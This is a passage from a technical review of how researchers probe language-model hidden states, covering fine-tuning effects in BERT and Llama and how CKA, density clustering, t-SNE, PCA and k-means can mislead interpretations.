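For parts of speech, fine-tuning increased the average cluster size from about four to more than 800 of the 16,860 training tokens, but raised accuracy by only 0.91 points. Accuracy was measured with neural networks with two hidden layers, which can draw curved boundaries around scattered groups. Such a network could already identify the part of speech about 91% of the time using the untuned model, so most of the information was there before tuning. Fine-tuning mainly gathered each label into fewer clusters. Zhou and Srikumar didn't run linear probes for this comparison, but a linear probe would probably have shown a larger gain, because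 it benefits from simpler geometry as well as from new information. So when a linear probe improves after fine-tuning, the model may only have rearranged information it already contained.

The number of clusters exaggerates the change. In the original DirectProbe experiments, the hidden states of RoBERTa-large formed 1,487 clusters for the same 17 parts of speech, although a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of the training data. A few misplaced tokens can block a very large number of merges. The clusters also come from the task's training examples, which the model had seen with their labels during tuning. Zhou and Srikumar found that the arrangement of labels in the training and test data became less alike after tuning in every case they could compare, so some of the tidier grouping doesn't extend to new text.

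Question type had the largest accuracy gain in all four of the smaller models, including a large rise of 16 points in BERT-tiny. It is also the only one of the five tasks for which Zhou and Srikumar probed the CLS token. Given the results of Mosbach and colleagues, some of that gain may come from information that moved into the CLS token from other tokens. Repeating the measurement with mean pooling could have tested this.

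In BERT-base, the labels for every task except question type were linearly separable before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning still moved them farther apart. In the earlier DirectProbe paper, the smallest gap between any two parts of speech grew from 0.30 to 0.77, and accuracy rose from 93.59% to 95.95%. Zhou and Srikumar tracked the cluster centres and saw them move in different directions and by different amounts, which suggests that the gap didn't grow simply because fine-tuning made all the vectors longer. They call it surprising that a model would change an arrangement that already works, but it is less surprising given that the usual training loss, like a probe's, can keep falling after the classes are separated.

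The same geometry helps explain how tuning on one task can harm another. Zhou and Srikumar probed BERT-base for the function of prepositions, such as whether "in" marks a place or a time. The untuned model reached 87.75%. Tuning on the closely related task of preposition roles raised this to 88.53%, while tuning on parts of speech lowered it to 83.24%. A part-of-speech tagger has to give all prepositions the same tag, so tuning moved them closer together, and all 40 function labels ended up closer to their nearest neighbours. The probes were neural networks, so the drop isn't just a loss of linear separability. Something similar may have happened to word order after tuning on SST-2, since a sentiment classifier has little need to distinguish a sentence from a copy with two words swapped.

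Fine-tuning reduced performance on the target task in only one of the 25 combinations of model and task that Zhou and Srikumar tested. BERT-small fell from 86.26% to 85.08% on the function of prepositions. This combination also had the lowest similarity between training and test data after tuning, 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that this divergence might be the cause, but add that one case is not enough evidence. The test set has 457 items, so the drop amounts to about five items. It is smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

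### How much training the model received

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) object in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* that such comparisons mix up the kind of task with the amount of training. Among the usual fine-tuning datasets, CoLA has about 8,500 examples and MNLI about 393,000. Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for five epochs (passes through the data) on each of five tasks, using the full dataset and then, where it was large enough, subsets of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples, and trained linear probes on the resulting models. The table shows how much the layer 12 result for detecting swapped words changed from the base model's 83.23%.

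| Tuned on | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (364,000 examples) | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI (393,000) | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |
| SST-2 (67,000) | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| CoLA (8,500) | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |

In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, the word-order probe's accuracy dropped to 54%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples avoided most of this drop, and the model still learned the task fairly well, classifying 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 91% with all the data. With 7,000 examples each, QQP and the sentiment task destroyed about the same amount of word-order information. A researcher who compared only the models trained on the full datasets would wrongly conclude that QQP destroys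 far more.

A larger dataset provides more varied examples and more weight updates. To find out which matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned a model for one epoch on all of QQP and repeated the smaller samples to match the number of updates. Accuracy on swapped words at layer 12 was then 73.25% with the full data and differed by only 0.10 points with 7,000 examples. MNLI gave a similar result, with differences of about 1.5 points. The number of updates therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect. Most of these results come from single runs, and repeated runs varied by up to a point, but the QQP effect is far larger than that.

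In these experiments, the task determined the direction of the change. At every size, fine-tuning on CoLA improved the detection of swapped words and fine-tuning on the other tasks made it worse. For the large datasets, the number of updates largely determined how big the change was. Mehrafarin and colleagues also don't compare pooling rules, so it is hard to say how much of the decline after fine-tuning on QQP affects the whole sentence's representation and how much affects only the vector they probed.

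The amount of training could explain some of the earlier findings, but not all of them. Mosbach and colleagues trained for three epochs on CoLA and one on SST-2, or roughly 800 and 2,100 updates. Their finding that SST-2 disturbed the models more may partly reflect the longer training, but the two tasks also have opposite effects on word order when the training sets are the same size. Durrani and colleagues found that the upper layers kept information about grammar after tuning on RTE and MRPC but lost some of it after SST-2 and MNLI, and took this as a sign of which tasks need grammar. The amount of training could explain that pattern equally well, since RTE and MRPC have 2,500 and 3,600 training examples, far fewer than the other two. It can't explain everything that Merchant and colleagues saw, because MNLI has about four times as many examples as SQuAD but changed BERT less.

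The amount of training also affects whether a later round of fine-tuning can undo an earlier one. When Mehrafarin and colleagues tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA, the probe results were close to those from CoLA alone, and in the reverse order they were close to those from SST-2 alone. After QQP, however, fine-tuning on MRPC, a similar paraphrase task with a hundredth of the data, left probe accuracy on swapped words near its QQP level. That doesn't prove that QQP had erased the information, because a short round of paraphrase training puts little pressure on the model to restore it.

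## Llama models tuned on many tasks: layer similarity and clusters

These BERT models were each fine-tuned on a single task, while instruction tuning covers many tasks at once. In 2024, two research groups studied how training on tasks changes much larger models, mostly from Meta's Llama family, without fitting probes. The first group measured how closely an instruction-tuned model's layers resemble those of models trained on one task each. The second looked for clusters of hidden states. Both found a change around the middle of the network, after which fine-tuned models organise inputs by task or by answer. Later researchers used probes to test some of these findings.

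### One specialist for each task

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) investigated which tasks Llama 2 7B already encodes after pre-training. The model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The tasks came from Flan 2021, a collection of more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten phrasings for each dataset. Some tasks require a label, such as the sentiment of a review, and others require a whole text, such as a translation. Zhao and colleagues chose not to use probes because tasks have different measures of success, so a result on sentiment is hard to compare with one on translation.

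Their method uses other models as the point of comparison:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on one task only. This is the control model for that task. Repeat for every task.
2. Fine-tune another copy on all the tasks together.
3. Give instructions from one task to the base model, the multi-task model and that task's control model. Store the last token's hidden state after each layer.
4. At each layer, measure how similar the base model's hidden states are to the control model's, and do the same for the multi-task model.

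A control model has specialised in its own task, so Zhao and colleagues use it as a reference for what that task requires. If the base model resembles the control model, they conclude that pre-training already encoded the task. If only the multi-task model does, they attribute the encoding to instruction tuning.

They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Suppose a task has n inputs. Let Y be the matrix whose rows are one model's hidden states for those inputs, and Z the same for the other model. The first step is to compute K = YYᵀ and L = ZZᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the hidden states for inputs i and j, so K records which inputs the first model treats as alike. The next step removes the average hidden state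 from each model:

K̃ = HKH and L̃ = HLH, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

where 1 is a column of n ones. The score is then

CKA = tr(K̃L̃) / √(tr(K̃K̃) · tr(L̃L̃))

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the two models have the same pattern of similarities, up to an overall scale. Rotating all of a model's hidden states together doesn't change the score.

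Zhao and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, their correction is the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Shared, transition and refinement layers

The base model closely resembled the control models in the early layers. Similarity then generally fell with depth and came to differ widely between tasks. It stayed high for closed-book question answering, commonsense reasoning, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis, but was low for translation, summarisation, reading comprehension, turning structured data into text, and coreference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next token is enough for it to encode the first group of tasks but not the second.

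The multi-task model behaved differently, and they divided its layers into three groups:

| Layers | Name | Similarity to the control models | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | Lower than the base model's on many tasks | General representations that all tasks use |
| 10–15 | Transition | High for every task | Change to task-specific representations |
| 16–32 | Refinement | Still high, though somewhat less so | Further shaping towards the output |

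Zhao and colleagues looked for the same boundaries in other measurements, including the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in a task's hidden states. This number was similar for the two models in the shared layers and began to be higher for the multi-task model in the transition layers. They read this as a sign of richer task-specific information.

Another was the reading difficulty of a task's text, used as a rough indicator of specialised vocabulary. The correlation between a task's reading grade and the multi-task model's CKA score rose from 0.11 at layer 10 to 0.38 at layer 15, then stayed near 0.4 for most of the remaining layers. For the base model it never exceeded 0.16. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in CKA score between tasks.

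Not all three groups reappeared on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues kept seven tasks out of the instruction tuning, including maths problems, question classification and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On several of these tasks, the base model was slightly closer to the control models up to layer 12. The multi-task model caught up in later layers and then became the closer of the two, but the scores varied so much between tasks that Zhao and colleagues could not identify transition layers.

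### Resemblance and decodability

Inferring encoded information from similarity is problematic because every control model began as a copy of the base model. The similarity between them therefore measures how much training on the control model's task moved the hidden states. A high score for sentiment analysis means that they moved little, which could be because the base model already encoded sentiment well or because the control model needed only a small change to turn existing information into an answer.

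A low score is even harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can rearrange information that was already there, as it did with parts of speech in BERT-tiny. The same may have happened with translation in Llama 2. Some of the gap could also come from a difference in the next token. At the last token of the prompt, the specialist's late layers have to prepare the first word of a translation, while the base model might be about to continue the instruction. Zhao and colleagues did not fit a probe that could show whether the base model lacked the information.

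CKA can stay close to 1 even when a model loses a property completely. Suppose four statements differ in topic and truth, and a model's hidden states have two coordinates. The topic coordinate is +10, +10, −10 and −10, and the truth coordinate is +1, −1, +1 and −1. A second model has the same topic coordinate, but its truth coordinate is always 0, so truth can't be recovered from it. The CKA between the two models is still 0.99995. A third model also has the same topic coordinate, but its truth coordinate is a hundred times larger than in the first. A boundary at zero still sorts all four statements correctly, but the CKA between the first and third models is only 0.02.

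Both failures also occur outside toy examples. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the components before the change in CKA exceeded the difference between two models trained from different random starts. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that CKA can also fall sharply when one of two separable classes is moved far enough, even if the same hyperplane still separates them with the same margin.

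CKA is mathematically related to linear probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two models. The average is taken over random targets, and each readout is penalised for large weights. A high score therefore gives some information about linear decoding in general. But researchers usually care about one property, and the average can stay high after that property has vanished, as it does in the truth example.

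Zhao and colleagues computed CKA separately within each task. For translation, the score measures how similarly two models arrange translation inputs relative to one another. It doesn't measure whether either model distinguishes translation requests from summary requests, so a probe could identify translation requests perfectly even though the base model scores low on translation.

The high scores in layers 10 to 15 also need a baseline. The control models and the multi-task model all learned to answer an instruction instead of continuing it, which may explain part of their similarity. Comparing the translation specialist with the sentiment specialist on translation inputs would measure that part. If their score were as high as the multi-task model's, there would be little reason to call these layers task-specific. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

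The first nine layers are interpreted as general because the multi-task model was less similar to the specialists there than the base model was. The amount of training could also explain this difference. The multi-task model trained for up to 100,000 steps with 64 examples per step, and each control model for up to 10,000 steps with 16, so the multi-task model could see up to 40 times as many examples, although training could stop early. If the specialists' early layers stayed near their starting point while the multi-task model's moved away, the score would fall even if the new representations were no more general than the old ones. Training a specialist for longer would have helped separate these explanations.

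Small datasets also bias CKA upwards when the vectors have many dimensions. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors in d dimensions, with independent normal entries, the expected score is about d/(d + n), which is 0.95 for 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Hidden states vary mainly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so their scores are still biased, but the dataset would have to be much smaller for the bias to get that large. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) traces the bias to the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself, and removes most of it with a corrected estimator.

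The bias also grows with the number of directions along which hidden states vary. From the transition layers on, the multi-task model's hidden states varied along more directions, and its CKA scores were also high there. Zhao and colleagues found no clear correlation between a task's dataset size and its CKA score, so the bias probably had a modest effect, but they didn't correct for it.

High similarity also didn't guarantee similar performance. Zhao and colleagues describe the multi-task model's transition layers as similar to those of all the control models, but on CB, a dataset that tests whether a text implies a claim, the multi-task model answered 49.6% of questions correctly and the control model 83.2%. On the held-out grammaticality task, the accuracies were 34.9% and 70.9%. They don't give the base model's accuracy on individual tasks, so it's unclear whether greater resemblance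 came with greater ability.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model at one size, and that full fine-tuning might change the layers more than LoRA does. Their claim that the middle layers change most is also based on comparisons with specialist models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models directly and found the sharpest drop in similarity near the output.

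### Clusters before instruction tuning

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen also used t-SNE to plot hidden states from different tasks together. At layer 1, the base and multi-task models looked alike. Between layers 10 and 15, the multi-task model formed more distinct clusters for the different kinds of task than the base model did, and its clusters became clearer in later layers. Unlike the CKA scores, these plots compare tasks with one another. But t-SNE can hide a separation that exists in the full space, so the base model may still distinguish the tasks even though its clusters look less distinct.

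Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, found clear task clusters in models without instruction tuning. They took tasks of three kinds (knowledge, linguistic and translation) from earlier work by Hendel and colleagues, had ChatGPT phrase each instruction in 50 ways, and grouped the hidden states with k-means. To score the groups they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which considers every pair of inputs and counts how often the clusters and the true labels agree on whether the pair belongs together. It then corrects for chance:

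ARI = (agreements − expected agreements) / (all pairs − expected agreements)

A perfect match scores 1 and random groups score about 0. The original LLaMA-7B, a base model, scored 0.872, and an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 0.756. The two models had different pre-training, so the lower score doesn't mean that tuning weakened the clusters. GPT-J-6B gives a closer comparison, since the base model scored 0.697 and a tuned version scored 0.749.

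Three broad categories are easier to separate than Flan's twelve, and differences in vocabulary may explain some of the clustering. Wu and Varshney also report only each model's best layer, and they sometimes applied t-SNE before k-means. Even so, their results make it unlikely that instruction tuning creates task clusters from nothing. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) later supported this with linear probes that were over 98% accurate on both base and post-trained models.

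### Finding clusters in the full space

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for clusters in the hidden states without projecting them onto a plane. They compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt and doesn't change the weights. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options labelled A to D. For each question, they took the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

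Their algorithm treats a cluster as a region where points are dense, with sparser regions around it. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the points spread locally. In d dimensions, a ball has to grow by a factor of about 2^(1/d) to contain twice as many points. The distances from each point to its 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours therefore give an estimate of d.
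2. Estimate the density at each point as ρ = k/(NV). Here N is the number of points, k is 16, and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches the 16th neighbour.
3. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all its 16 nearest neighbours and doesn't lie in the neighbourhood of any denser point.
4. Give every other point the same label as its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each point leads uphill to a peak.
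5. For each pair of neighbouring clusters, find the densest point on their border, called the saddle point.
6. Merge two clusters if the density at a peak isn't significantly higher than at the saddle point. Repeat until every remaining peak passes this test.

The last step prevents random fluctuations in density from counting as clusters. The threshold Z sets how large the difference has to be, and Doimo and colleagues used the software's default of 1.6. Users don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters don't have to be roughly round, as they do for k-means.

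### Subjects in early layers, answers in late layers

With five examples in the prompt, early layers formed clusters that closely matched the exam subjects. In Llama 3 8B, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 drew more than 80% of their points from a single subject. Without examples, the match was much weaker in both the base and the fine-tuned model, and the base models' ARI stayed below 0.27. Fine-tuning mainly affected the second half of the network, where four or five large clusters formed by answer letter. The table gives the approximate highest scores for three models, and accuracy is the share of all test questions answered correctly.

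| Model | Accuracy, five examples | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Subject ARI, five examples | Answer ARI, few-shot | Answer ARI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.8% | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.5% | 79.0% | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.1% | 59.9% | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.20 |

The two smaller models had similar accuracy whether they were few-shot prompted or fine-tuned, but the two methods arranged their hidden states differently. In Llama 3 70B, the late layers looked much more alike under the two methods.

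In Llama 3 8B, the number of clusters fell after about layer 16 in the base model too, whether or not the prompt contained examples, so fine-tuning doesn't cause the change in the middle of the network. It did alter what the model did after that point. Doimo and colleagues compared each question's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, and found that the overlap in Llama 3 8B and Mistral fell from about 0.5 at layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17. Their training was also much narrower than Flan, with at most 1,439 questions, all answered by a single letter.

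The subject clusters may come largely from repeated text. Doimo and colleagues took the solved examples from a part of MMLU that has only five per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, as the results suggest, all five-example prompts in a subject contained the same five questions in varying order. Early layers could group these prompts by their shared wording without representing the subject abstractly. Llama 2 7B fits this explanation, since its subject ARI was 0.76 although it answered only 45.9% of questions correctly. Using different examples for every question in a subject would be a better test.

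The answer scores look low for a different reason. The main text appears to score clusters against the correct answers, in which case the model's mistakes limit the result. Suppose a model's clusters match its chosen letters perfectly, the four letters are equally common, and its mistakes are spread evenly. With accuracy a, the ARI against the correct answers is about

(a² + (1 − a)²/3 − 1/4) / (3/4)

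For the three fine-tuned models in the table, this limit is 0.28, 0.52 and 0.22, only a little above the reported scores, so their clusters may follow the chosen letter quite closely. However, according to one caption in the appendix, the labels were the model's predicted letters, and the limit would not apply to those labels.

### What density clustering misses

Clustering in the full space avoids the distortions of a t-SNE plot, but the result still depends on the settings and on the quality of the density estimates. Doimo and colleagues report that changing Z by 2.1 shifts the answer ARI in Llama 3 8B by about 0.3, more than the difference between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning in that model. The subject clusters with five examples were more stable, and their ARI stayed near 0.8 when Z rose to 4. Density estimates also become unreliable above an intrinsic dimension of roughly 15 to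 20, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 21 near the middle of the network.

The method also relies on distances, so, like a PCA plot, it can miss a linearly decodable property that shifts the hidden states only slightly. Doimo and colleagues similarly note that, for the answer letters, a model can be accurate even when many questions lie close to the boundary between two answers, as long as they are on the correct side. The density then has no clear gap at that boundary.

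A linear rule can recover information that the clusters don't reflect. Given five examples, Llama 3 8B chose the correct letter 65.1% of the time by applying its output matrix, a linear map, to the final hidden state. A linear rule could therefore recover the answer far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the answer ARI stayed below 0.05, and in the last layers a single cluster contained 70% of the questions. The weak subject clusters in prompts without examples are likewise poor evidence that the base model fails to encode the subject, and Doimo and colleagues didn't train a probe to find out.

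## Instructions in OLMo-2: overlapping plots, separable classes

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues plotted hidden states and trained a probe on them. Some tasks overlapped in the plots, but the probe identified the right task more than 98% of the time. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages: the base model, after instruction tuning, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Each stage starts from the weights of the previous one, so any difference between stages comes from post-training. Wu and Varshney's comparison of LLaMA-7B with Llama 2 lacked that control.

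### Eight tasks, read from one punctuation mark

| Group | Task | What the model should output |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Comparative | The adjective's comparative form |
| Adjectives | Antonym | The adjective's opposite |
| Animals | Colour | The animal's most typical colour |
| Animals | Flight | Whether the animal can fly |
| BIG-bench | Metaphor | Whether a sentence interprets a metaphor correctly |
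| BIG-bench | Implicature | Whether an indirect reply means yes or no |
| BIG-bench | Counting | The number of objects in a list |
| BIG-bench | Sarcasm | Which of two statements is sarcastic |

The adjective and animal tasks form two pairs. The tasks in each pair use the same queries with different instructions. For example, "cold" should lead to "colder" under one instruction and "hot" under the other. The remaining four tasks come from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models.

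Every prompt gives the instruction before the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues took the hidden state of the instruction's last token, which is always a full stop or a colon, so the query can't affect it. A full stop carries almost no information about the task by itself, so any task information a probe finds there must have come from the earlier words through attention.

To vary the wording, they had ChatGPT-5-nano rephrase each instruction in 200 ways and checked the results by hand.

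### Seven axes and a flat plot

The plots came from linear discriminant analysis. Unlike PCA, this method uses the labels. It looks for directions w with a high value of

(variance between class means along w) / (variance within classes along w)

Eight class means can differ along at most seven independent directions, just as three points can differ along at most two. The method can therefore yield up to seven axes for eight tasks, and a two-dimensional plot shows only two of them.

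A two-dimensional plot can lose much of the separation between classes. Suppose every pair of the eight class means is six standard deviations apart. A linear probe can then tell any two classes apart with 99.9% accuracy. The means vary equally along seven axes, so a plot of any two axes shows only two sevenths of the variation between the means. If the means form a regular octagon in the plot, neighbours appear 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the best line between two neighbours classifies 79% of their points correctly.

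Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe their task clusters as well defined but not always separable by a line, and give the comparative and antonym tasks as an example. They suggest that the separation lies in dimensions that the plot leaves out. The probe result fits that explanation, since a probe can use all the dimensions.

### Weak differences in many dimensions

A probe can even succeed when no single dimension separates the classes well. Suppose two equally common classes differ in 100 independent dimensions, and in each dimension their means lie half a standard deviation apart. If the values are normally distributed, the best linear rule has an accuracy of

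Φ(D/2)

where D is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Distances along independent dimensions combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so m dimensions give D = 0.5√m.

| Dimensions used | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 79% |
| 100 | 5.00 | 99.4% |

A scatter plot of any two of these dimensions shows two clouds that overlap almost completely. The probe adds up the 100 weak signals.

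PCA would still separate the classes if nothing else varied much. The variance along the line through the two class means is 7.25, with 1 from the spread within each class and 2.5² = 6.25 from the gap between them. Every perpendicular direction has a variance of 1, so the class direction would be the first principal component.

The data could also vary along two directions unrelated to the classes, such as the length and formality of the instruction, each with a variance of 25. These directions would become the axes of the PCA plot and hide the classes, but the probe could give them zero weight and keep its 99.4% accuracy.

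Two-group k-means fails for a similar reason. It searches for the split that minimizes the variance within groups. Splitting a normal distribution with variance v at its mean reduces that variance by 2v/π, or about 16 when v is 25, while splitting by class reduces it by only about 6.25. So k-means divides the instructions by length or formality, and its groups match the classes no better than chance.

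PCA and k-means can also disagree. If the unrelated directions had variances of 9 instead of 25, they would still take up both axes of the PCA plot, but splitting the data along either one would reduce the within-cluster variance by only 5.7, so k-means would find the classes.

Large unrelated variance is common in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five of the 768 coordinates dominate the similarity between hidden states in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. After they removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. Yet these coordinates did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. They correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, which is a concern for any study that reads the hidden state at a full stop.

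In their tests, standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) largely corrected the problem. This works less well when the unrelated variation lies along a direction that combines many coordinates, because each coordinate may then have an ordinary variance.

### What t-SNE can exaggerate

t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong. It turns the distances d from each point i into shares,

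p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

and then arranges points on a plane so that similar shares result. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point.

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the plot, because the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to show that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no clustering. The paper measures clustering with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a)/max(a, b).

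If a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances raises a to 10.05 and b to 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly this effect, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance.

The nearest neighbours are the same in both datasets, so such a plot reflects some real structure. But the width of its gaps doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. This alone makes the clearer t-SNE clusters in the instruction-tuned Llama 2 weak evidence that tuning moved the tasks farther apart.

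Small changes in the data can also alter a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1% or less. Depending on the change, t-SNE drew strikingly different plots. In another example, adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters merged them in the plot.

t-SNE can also fail to show strong clusters that exist in real datasets, as Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) demonstrate in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*. Better settings don't solve the problem, because t-SNE can show the clusters less clearly even when its loss is lower.

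The choice of tasks and perplexity can change how distinct a model's clusters look in a t-SNE plot. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) applied t-SNE to the final layer of three GPT-2 models. With four tasks and a perplexity of 5, they judged the largest model's clusters to be less distinct than the middle-sized model's, and suggested that larger models might have more abstract representations. With three tasks and a perplexity of 3, the largest model had the clearest clusters, which they took as support for their probe results.

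The probes identified the task with 67%, 60% and 73% accuracy, from the smallest model to the largest. The second set of plots doesn't fully match these results either, because the tasks looked better separated in the middle model than in the smallest, yet the middle model had the lowest probe accuracy.

### A check that depends on the plot

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, a review of biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often look at a plot to confirm what they already expect, and warned that this may lead to bias.

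 The review (2025) also found that researchers in these fields use PCA much more often than t-SNE.

An early analysis of fine-tuned BERT models shows that a check on such a plot is not always independent of it. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues plotted the tokens of a question and its passage at each layer and described four phases: the model groups words by topic, connects related entities, brings the question close to the relevant facts, and finally separates the answer from everything else.

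They tried PCA, t-SNE and a third projection method, and presented the PCA plots because these had the most distinct clusters. To check that the clusters exist in the full space, they ran k-means there. But for each layer they set k to the number of clusters they had seen in the PCA plot, and reported that the results agreed.

K-means and PCA would tend to agree even without distinct clusters in the data. Ding and He, in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the principal components would give the best assignment if k-means could assign points to groups by degrees rather than all or nothing. For example, with k = 2, k-means cuts a single elongated cloud across its longest axis, which is also the horizontal axis of the PCA plot.

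Any gap visible in a PCA plot also exists in the full space, because projecting points onto a plane never moves them farther apart. But the plot can hide gaps that lie in other dimensions, and choosing k from the plot makes those harder to find.

Real clusters may also have a simpler cause than the one a researcher has in mind. In one plot by van Aken and colleagues, the tokens at layer 7 cluster by sentence, which the researchers attribute to positional information. In GPT-2, the first token was separate from all the others in most layers, and they had to leave it out to see anything else.

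Similarly, the question in their main example is about a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the relevant sentence contains nearly all of those words. Shared vocabulary could bring the question and the fact together in the plot. Their better evidence for this phase is that probes (here, small neural networks) identified relevant facts more accurately in the higher layers of two of the three kinds of model.

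### The most prominent feature wins

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested methods that search for a model's knowledge without using labels. Each film review appears twice, once ending in "positive" and once in "negative". The researchers normalise the hidden states for each ending and subtract one from the other. The difference should reflect which ending fits the review, and PCA or k-means then uses these differences to divide the reviews into two groups.

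This worked well on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. But when they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, both methods sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Logistic regression, which uses the labels, continued to work well, so the sentiment was still linearly decodable even though it was no longer the largest difference.

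A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion that the review was positive or negative, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the sentiment. The same happened in an instruction-tuned version of the language model T5, though the result was clear only when the opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end.

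They also examined contrast-consistent search, a method designed to find knowledge by requiring a statement and its negation to have probabilities that add up to 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two endings, its loss is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. But both terms are zero for a probe that tracks any yes-or-no property of the review, such as whether "Banana" follows it, by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The loss therefore can't distinguish knowledge from any other such property, and the result depends on which one training happens to find. With the added words, some random starts produced a probe that detected "Banana" perfectly.

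*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix such methods by clustering the hidden states and then normalising them within each cluster, which removes the feature that separates the clusters. This should help when the most prominent feature is a distraction, but if that feature is the property of interest, normalising could remove it.

### What the 98% may reflect

The probe on OLMo-2 was trained with labels, so it didn't have to rely on the most prominent feature. With eight equally common tasks, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Its accuracy of over 98% shows that the tasks are linearly decodable, but not which difference between the instructions the probe used.

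The wording of the instructions could explain much of this separability. Instructions about animals probably mention animals, and those about sarcasm probably mention sarcasm. The original instructions for the two adjective tasks differ only in their last words, "comparative form" and "antonym". Many of the 200 rephrasings must keep such words or close synonyms, so a word-only baseline might also exceed 98%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't report such a baseline, the layer they probed, or the size of the test set.

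Punctuation could also help a probe. Of the eight original instructions, only the one about sarcasm ends in a colon. If its rephrasings kept the colon, a probe could identify that task from the colon alone.

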